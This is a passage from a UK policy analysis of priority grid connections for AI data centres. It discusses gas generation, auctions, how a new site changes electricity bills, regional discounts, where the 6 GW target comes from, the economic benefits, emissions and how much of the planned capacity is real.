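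The argument for letting data centres run on gas temporarily is that a project worth billions of pounds may otherwise go abroad, where it might also run on gas. But the policy conflicts with the Covenant's expectation that strategic data centres support clean power. The permission may also be hard to keep temporary, because a developer that has bought a power station will want to use it for longer than a few years. If the grid connection slips from 2032 to 2035, ministers would have to choose between extending the permission and shutting down a working data centre.

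A site that generates its own power needs a gas supply large enough for a power station. It also needs spare generators, since there is no grid to fall back on when one fails. Neighbours may object to the noise and exhaust.

Combining a small amount of generation with a non-firm connection would be much cleaner. The 100 MW data centre in the earlier example would emit about 350,000 tonnes a year if it ran entirely on gas. If it took grid power for most of the year and used gas only to cover the cuts during those 80 hours, the gas would emit about 1,200 tonnes. This works only where the grid can already supply most of the power, such as at a substation that is full at peak times. It would not help a site with no line to it.

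### Auctions

An auction could bring power sooner to the winner by giving already available capacity to the company that values it most, but it would not add capacity or speed up construction.

An auction would let NESO choose when several projects on the government's list want the same spare capacity. The highest bidder would get the connection.

Auctions would also address the low price of a place in the queue, because the winner would pay close to what the place is worth. That value would go to the public or to other electricity customers instead of to whoever applied first. A commitment fee addresses the low price only indirectly, by making it expensive to fail.

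The UK Government suggested that capacity it had reserved in advance might also be auctioned. In a future growth zone, competitive bidding would give the expected developer's rivals a fair chance and might make ministers less open to accusations of favouritism.

Auctions had little support in Ofgem's call for input. The main difficulty is that the highest bidder may not be the most useful project. If a data centre can pay £300,000 per megawatt and a port can pay £50,000, the data centre will win, even if the port would do more to cut emissions. That conflicts with the purpose of a strategic list, which is to let ministers favour projects for reasons other than money.

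Ministers could hold auctions in which data centres bid only against each other. They could also accept bids in something other than cash, for instance by giving the connection to the data centre that would accept the most hours of reduced power. Either approach would need careful rules to deter companies from bidding high and then failing to build, and local auctions may attract too few bidders to produce a sensible price.

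The consultation gave auctions a single question and offered no design.

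## Costs, bills and economic benefits

The government set out its economic reasoning in Annex A of the March consultation, which lists costs and benefits but quantifies almost none of them. The government promised a separate analysis, but it is unclear whether this has been published.

### What Annex A counts

Most of the costs in the annex are administrative. Network companies would have to read the new rules and plan for them, and officials, Ofgem and NESO would have to develop and run them. The only figure is Ofgem's estimate that redesigning the network under the previous reform, TMO4+, would cost NESO £8 million. The government expected the priority scheme to cost about the same or less, and consumers would pay through network charges.

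Two other costs could be much larger. Building a connection earlier brings the spending forward, which makes it more expensive in today's terms. Delays may also harm the projects that strategic ones overtake. The government did not estimate this harm, and its summary table lists the costs to society as "N/A".

The main benefit is that strategic projects would connect sooner, which would bring forward investment and jobs. Bringing investment forward is worth less than creating it. If a £2 billion data centre opens in 2029 instead of 2033, the country gains four years of output from it. It gains the £2 billion of investment only if the developer would otherwise have abandoned the project or built it abroad. Any losses to projects pushed back in the connection queue reduce the gain.

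The government also expected a more realistic queue to reduce network companies' work and prevent unnecessary construction. That benefit comes mainly from removing speculative projects, because giving a project priority does not shorten the queue.

The government expected priority connections to have a small net effect, which is hard to reconcile with its other claims. DSIT said in November 2025 that its measures for AI Growth Zones would bring up to £100 billion of additional investment and more than 10,000 jobs. Those measures include faster connections, planning reform and cheaper electricity, but if priority connections accounted for even a tenth of the investment, their effect would not be small.

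### How a new data centre changes bills

Annex A says that priority connections could raise or lower electricity bills, depending on how much new network the strategic projects need.

Suppose the network costs C pounds a year to build and run, and customers use E megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. If they all pay the same rate, the network charge is C/E per MWh. A new data centre adds some cost, ΔC, and some energy, ΔE, so the charge becomes:

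(C + ΔC) / (E + ΔE)

This is lower than the old charge only if:

ΔC / ΔE < C / E

In other words, everyone else's charge falls if the new site costs less to serve, per MWh, than existing customers do on average.

The table applies the formula to a 500 MW data centre that runs at 80% of its capacity and so uses about 3.5 million MWh a year. The other figures are invented. The network costs £10 billion a year and carries 250 million MWh, which makes the starting charge £40 per MWh. Each pound spent on new equipment adds 7p a year to the network's costs.

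| | Site with spare capacity nearby | Site that needs new lines |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of new equipment | £300 million | £3 billion |
| Added cost a year | £21 million | £210 million |
| Added cost per added MWh | £6 | £60 |
| New charge per MWh | £39.53 | £40.28 |
| Effect on a home using 2.7 MWh a year | Saves £1.27 | Pays 75p more |

The break-even point is £2 billion of new equipment. One data centre makes little difference to a household, but 12 would total 6 GW, the capacity the government wants by 2030. The household would save about £13 a year if all 12 were like the first site, and pay about £8 a year more if they were all like the second.

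A data centre uses roughly the same amount of electricity wherever it is, but the cost of connecting it can vary greatly by location. A site beside a substation with spare capacity may need only a short cable, while one in a congested area may need new lines, especially if it adds to demand at the busiest times. A flexible connection can reduce the cost of connecting a site in a congested area.

Developers have not generally built data centres where they would cost the network least. In *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy counted 348 data centre sites in the UK at the end of 2025, including 218 in London and 14 in Scotland.

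Timing also affects bills, because the network company needs to start recovering its costs before the data centre reaches full demand. If the cheaper site in the table used only a tenth of its expected electricity in its first year, it would add £60 of cost per MWh and push bills up slightly. If the data centre were never built, the network would have no extra energy to spread the added cost over.

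#### What the formula leaves out

Electricity users pay most of the cost of the transmission network, mostly through fixed charges rather than a rate per MWh, according to Consumer Scotland, a public body that represents consumers. Households tend to pay these charges through the standing charge, a daily amount that does not depend on how much electricity they use. A new data centre could still reduce what others pay, but the saving would depend on how Ofgem divides the fixed charges between homes and large sites.

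The formula also covers only network costs. A large new user can raise the wholesale price of electricity if expensive gas power stations have to run more often to supply it, and the increase could outweigh a saving of a pound or two on network charges.

In the Covenant, HM Treasury said growth in data centres "should help spread energy system costs across a larger base". That is true of the first site in the table but not the second. The Covenant's test that data centres pay a fair share of energy costs could protect other customers, but only if the rules require an expensive site to pay for the extra network it needs.

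### Cheaper electricity in some growth zones

The government plans electricity discounts for some AI Growth Zones. The maximum discount in Scotland, £24 per MWh, would save the 500 MW data centre in the example about £84 million a year. The lower maximums would save it about £56 million in Cumbria and £49 million in the North East. DSIT estimates a saving of up to £80 million a year for a site of that size.

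DSIT says the discounts will cost other billpayers nothing, because savings elsewhere in the system will fund them. When Scottish wind farms generate more than the lines to England can carry, NESO pays some of them to generate less and pays power stations south of the bottleneck to replace the lost electricity. Consumers cover these payments, known as constraint costs, through their bills. A data centre in Scotland can use some of the surplus, so NESO pays less. The government would pass that saving to the data centre by exempting it from some charges.

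Suppose NESO saves £80 for each MWh the data centre uses while the lines are full, and they are full for 30% of the year. The average saving over the year is £24 per MWh. If the data centre gets a £24 discount per MWh, it receives the whole saving, and other customers are no better or worse off.

The saving will shrink if the network improves. The government said in its *Reformed National Pricing (RNP) delivery plan* that Ofgem would allow up to £70 billion of investment in the transmission network over five years, which would help reduce constraint costs. If new lines halved the hours of congestion in the example, the saving would fall to £12 per MWh. A discount that stayed at £24 would then cost other customers £42 million a year.

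The government has some protection against this. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) explains that the published figures are caps and that the actual discounts should match the savings. DSIT also plans a review in 2030. But a data centre company will want a discount it can rely on for longer than that, and ministers may find it hard to withdraw one after a company has built in a particular place because of it.

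The promise of no extra cost also depends on the discount attracting the data centre. If a developer would have built in the North East anyway, other customers would have kept the whole saving without the discount. This is plausible because ten large data centres in the region had planning permission before the government announced the zone.

The supplier Octopus Energy told a parliamentary committee that the Scottish discounts imitate zonal pricing "without truly realising the benefits". Under zonal pricing, wholesale electricity would be cheaper for everyone in areas with a surplus, so a Scottish port or factory would have the same incentive as a data centre. The government rejected zonal pricing in favour of a single national price.

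The discounts are also politically awkward. On 6 December 2026 the Scottish Greens criticised them in *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres bills*, pointing out that household bills were about to rise. DSIT had said it would consult on how the discounts would work, but no detailed scheme appears to have followed.

### Where the 6 GW target comes from

The government's case for giving data centres priority grid connections rests partly on an estimate that the UK needs 6 GW of capacity by 2030. In official documents, HM Treasury applies this figure to AI data centres, while Clark and colleagues apply it to all data centres.

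The government has defined the 6 GW figure in terms of AI since it first appeared, as a forecast in DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025). The department said the UK would need at least 6 GW of "AI-capable" capacity, three times the total capacity of its existing data centres.

The forecasts behind the roadmap are less clear. DSIT (2025) published projections by the consultancy McKinsey in an evidence annex. In the middle scenario, demand reaches 6.3 GW in 2030, including ordinary computing such as databases and websites. At the growth rate given in the annex, ordinary computing would account for roughly 1.8 GW, leaving about 4.5 GW for AI. The 6 GW figure may therefore have begun as an estimate for all computing.

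The UK already has about 2 GW of data centres, so a target of 6 GW for all computing would require about 4 GW more. A 6 GW target for AI alone could require nearly 6 GW more because, according to DSIT, most existing sites are not suitable for intensive AI work.

McKinsey's figures also measure only the power that computers use. If the 6 GW target does the same, data centres that meet the Covenant's efficiency standard could need up to 7.8 GW from the grid, including power for cooling and lighting.

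DSIT warned that UK supply could fall short of demand by up to 5 GW by 2030. This estimate compares the highest demand forecast, 8.5 GW, with the 3.3 GW of supply expected if the government does nothing. Under the middle demand forecast, the shortage would be 3 GW. McKinsey's middle supply scenario, which assumes an end to connection delays, reaches 5.3 GW. That supports the argument that faster connections would help, although DSIT described all of these projections as preliminary and not an agreed government forecast.

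### Sovereignty, investment and productivity

#### Control over computing

HM Treasury argues that the NHS, defence and other critical services should not depend entirely on overseas data centres. If computing power became scarce worldwide, a country with its own data centres would have more options.

This is a good reason to have some data centres in Britain, but it does not obviously require 6 GW of them. DSIT expects the public sector to need at most 0.2 GW by 2030, and said that existing data centres meet the country's "sovereign demand". Some private services, such as banking, also need computers nearby, either to respond quickly or to keep sensitive data in the country, but training an AI model usually does not.

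Building data centres in Britain also gives the country only partial control over them. Alexander found that large American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, dominate the planned construction. DSIT acknowledged that foreign organisations might still be able to access sensitive data in centres built in Britain. The sovereignty argument is therefore strongest for a small number of secure sites that serve hospitals or the armed forces, wherever they are, and weaker as a reason to prioritise every project in a growth zone.

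#### Investment

DSIT's roadmap cited £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres over the previous 12 months. But companies often announce sums that they will spend over several years, if at all. *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site* (Stan, 2026) reported official estimates of £11.2 billion of actual investment in digital infrastructure in 2025. This was three times the figure under the previous method of measurement, but 4% less than in 2024.

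Much of the money spent on AI data centres also leaves the country. DSIT noted that the largest technology companies often rely on imported equipment, and the chips in an AI data centre are very expensive. A £3 billion project could therefore add much less than £3 billion to the British economy.

The economic value of existing data centres is uncertain because they are not a separate industry in official statistics. Clark and colleagues cite a techUK estimate, based on an average of studies from several countries, that data centres add £4.7 billion a year to the economy. That is less than 0.2% of national output, while the sites use about 2.5% of the country's electricity. The estimate does not include everything that other businesses do with the computing, which could be worth far more.

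#### Productivity

The government expects AI to make workers more productive. DSIT cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that widespread use of AI could add up to 1.5% to annual productivity growth. If that is even roughly right, the gain would be far larger than any from building the data centres.

Most of that gain comes from using AI, though, and a company in Leeds can use a model running in Norway. Building more data centres in Britain would raise productivity across the economy only if businesses could not get enough computing elsewhere, or needed it close by. That could happen if AI use keeps growing quickly, but Annex A makes a narrower argument, that average productivity may rise because data centres are a highly productive industry. That effect would be small because so few people work in them.

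#### Jobs

Data centres create few permanent jobs for their cost. The £10 billion campus planned at Blyth should create one permanent job for every £25 million spent, and Nscale's site at Loughton one for every £8 million.

Clark and colleagues note that construction creates more jobs, although these are temporary. Suppliers may also gain work. Even so, jobs are a poor reason to choose a data centre over a factory that needs the same substation.

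Local councils have a stronger financial interest because those in England will be able to keep all the growth in business rates, a tax on commercial property, from AI Growth Zones for 25 years. DSIT expects this to provide about £5 million to £10 million a year per completed site. Some of that money could otherwise be spent elsewhere, so part of the local gain is a transfer from the rest of the country. EconoTimes' *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts* (2026) reports that an industry taskforce wants councils to keep more of the rates from data centres. Donald Campbell of the campaign group Foxglove warned that this could shift costs onto national services.

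#### The price of power

A faster connection does not make British electricity cheaper. CMS quotes a committee of MPs who found that UK industrial electricity prices were the highest in Europe and around four times those in the United States. In *High energy prices threaten UK AI world-leading status*, the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, listed electricity prices, planning restrictions and grid delays as obstacles to building data centres.

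The UK's higher electricity prices raise total costs by less than the price difference suggests. DSIT estimated that training a model like GPT-4 at a large data centre would cost about £9.5 billion in the UK, roughly £1 billion more than in the United States. A company in a hurry might pay that for an earlier connection, but priority in the queue will not attract one that can train its models anywhere and get power just as soon in a cheaper country.

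### Carbon emissions

DSIT estimated that AI computing in the UK would cause 34 million to 123 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions from 2025 to 2035, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the country's expected total. The estimate depends mainly on how fast AI use grows and how quickly the electricity system moves away from fossil fuels. If the government meets its goal of at least 95% clean generation by 2030, emissions should be near the bottom of the range.

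These figures cover all AI computing, so priority connections would account for only part of them. The effect of priority on emissions depends on which power stations supply the extra demand. For example, a 200 MW data centre might connect in 2029 instead of 2033 and use 1.4 million MWh a year. Generating that electricity would emit about 28,000 tonnes a year if 95% of it were clean and gas provided the rest, or about 560,000 tonnes if gas power stations had to supply all of it.

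The lower figure is more likely where the data centre uses wind power that the network would otherwise waste, and the higher figure on a still winter evening. Location therefore affects emissions as well as bills. Priority could reduce emissions if it went to a project like the port in the government's example, which would use electricity to replace fossil fuels.

Large data centre companies often sign power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from particular wind or solar farms. These agreements can help developers finance new projects, but Clark and colleagues note that some studies question whether the agreements reduce emissions. A contract with a wind farm that would have operated anyway adds no clean power.

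### How much of the planned capacity is real

The day after the government announced the Covenant, the organisation Science Works published an analysis suggesting that grid connections were not the only problem. It found that only 13% of planned data centre capacity was under construction and that more than two-fifths had no announced tenant (Koopman, 2026, *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*). Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, told Koopman that UK demand for computing "might be low too".

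It is unclear how Science Works compiled its figures or who funds its work, so its findings should be treated with some caution. The 13% depends heavily on what counts as planned. In data that Alexander compiled for Watershed Investigations, an environmental journalism group, planned or announced projects total nearly 20 GW, but only 5.3 GW of that belongs to established data centre operators. Thirteen per cent would be about 2.6 GW of the larger total but only 0.7 GW of the smaller one.

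ITPro's *The UK is running on fumes* (2026) reports that the property firm Savills counted 242 MW under construction across the UK, about 1% of the larger total above and 5% of the smaller. Savills may leave out some sites that companies are building for their own use. Counting is also difficult because planning applications do not have to identify a building as a data centre. Computer Weekly had to estimate the capacity of many sites in its analysis from their floor area.

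These sources agree that developers have started building only a small part of what they have planned. The rest may be speculative, but a serious grid shortage would also keep the share under construction low, because developers rarely commit the money to build before they have a reliable connection date.

The figure on tenants has the same problem, since many customers will not sign without a firm connection date. Some companies also keep their customers confidential. Stone could be right that demand is weak, but a lack of announced tenants is not enough to show it. Announced tenants can also pull out, as Microsoft did at Loughton. Alexander reports that the growth zone in Lanarkshire has announced only one tenant, the American company CoreWeave, which would be vulnerable if investors lost confidence in AI.

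The pace of construction is a more direct reason to doubt the 2030 target. According to Savills, developers completed a record 231 MW in 2025 and 48 MW in the first quarter of 2026, with about 66 MW more due by the end of the year. Even at the 2025 pace, adding 4 GW would take about 17 years.
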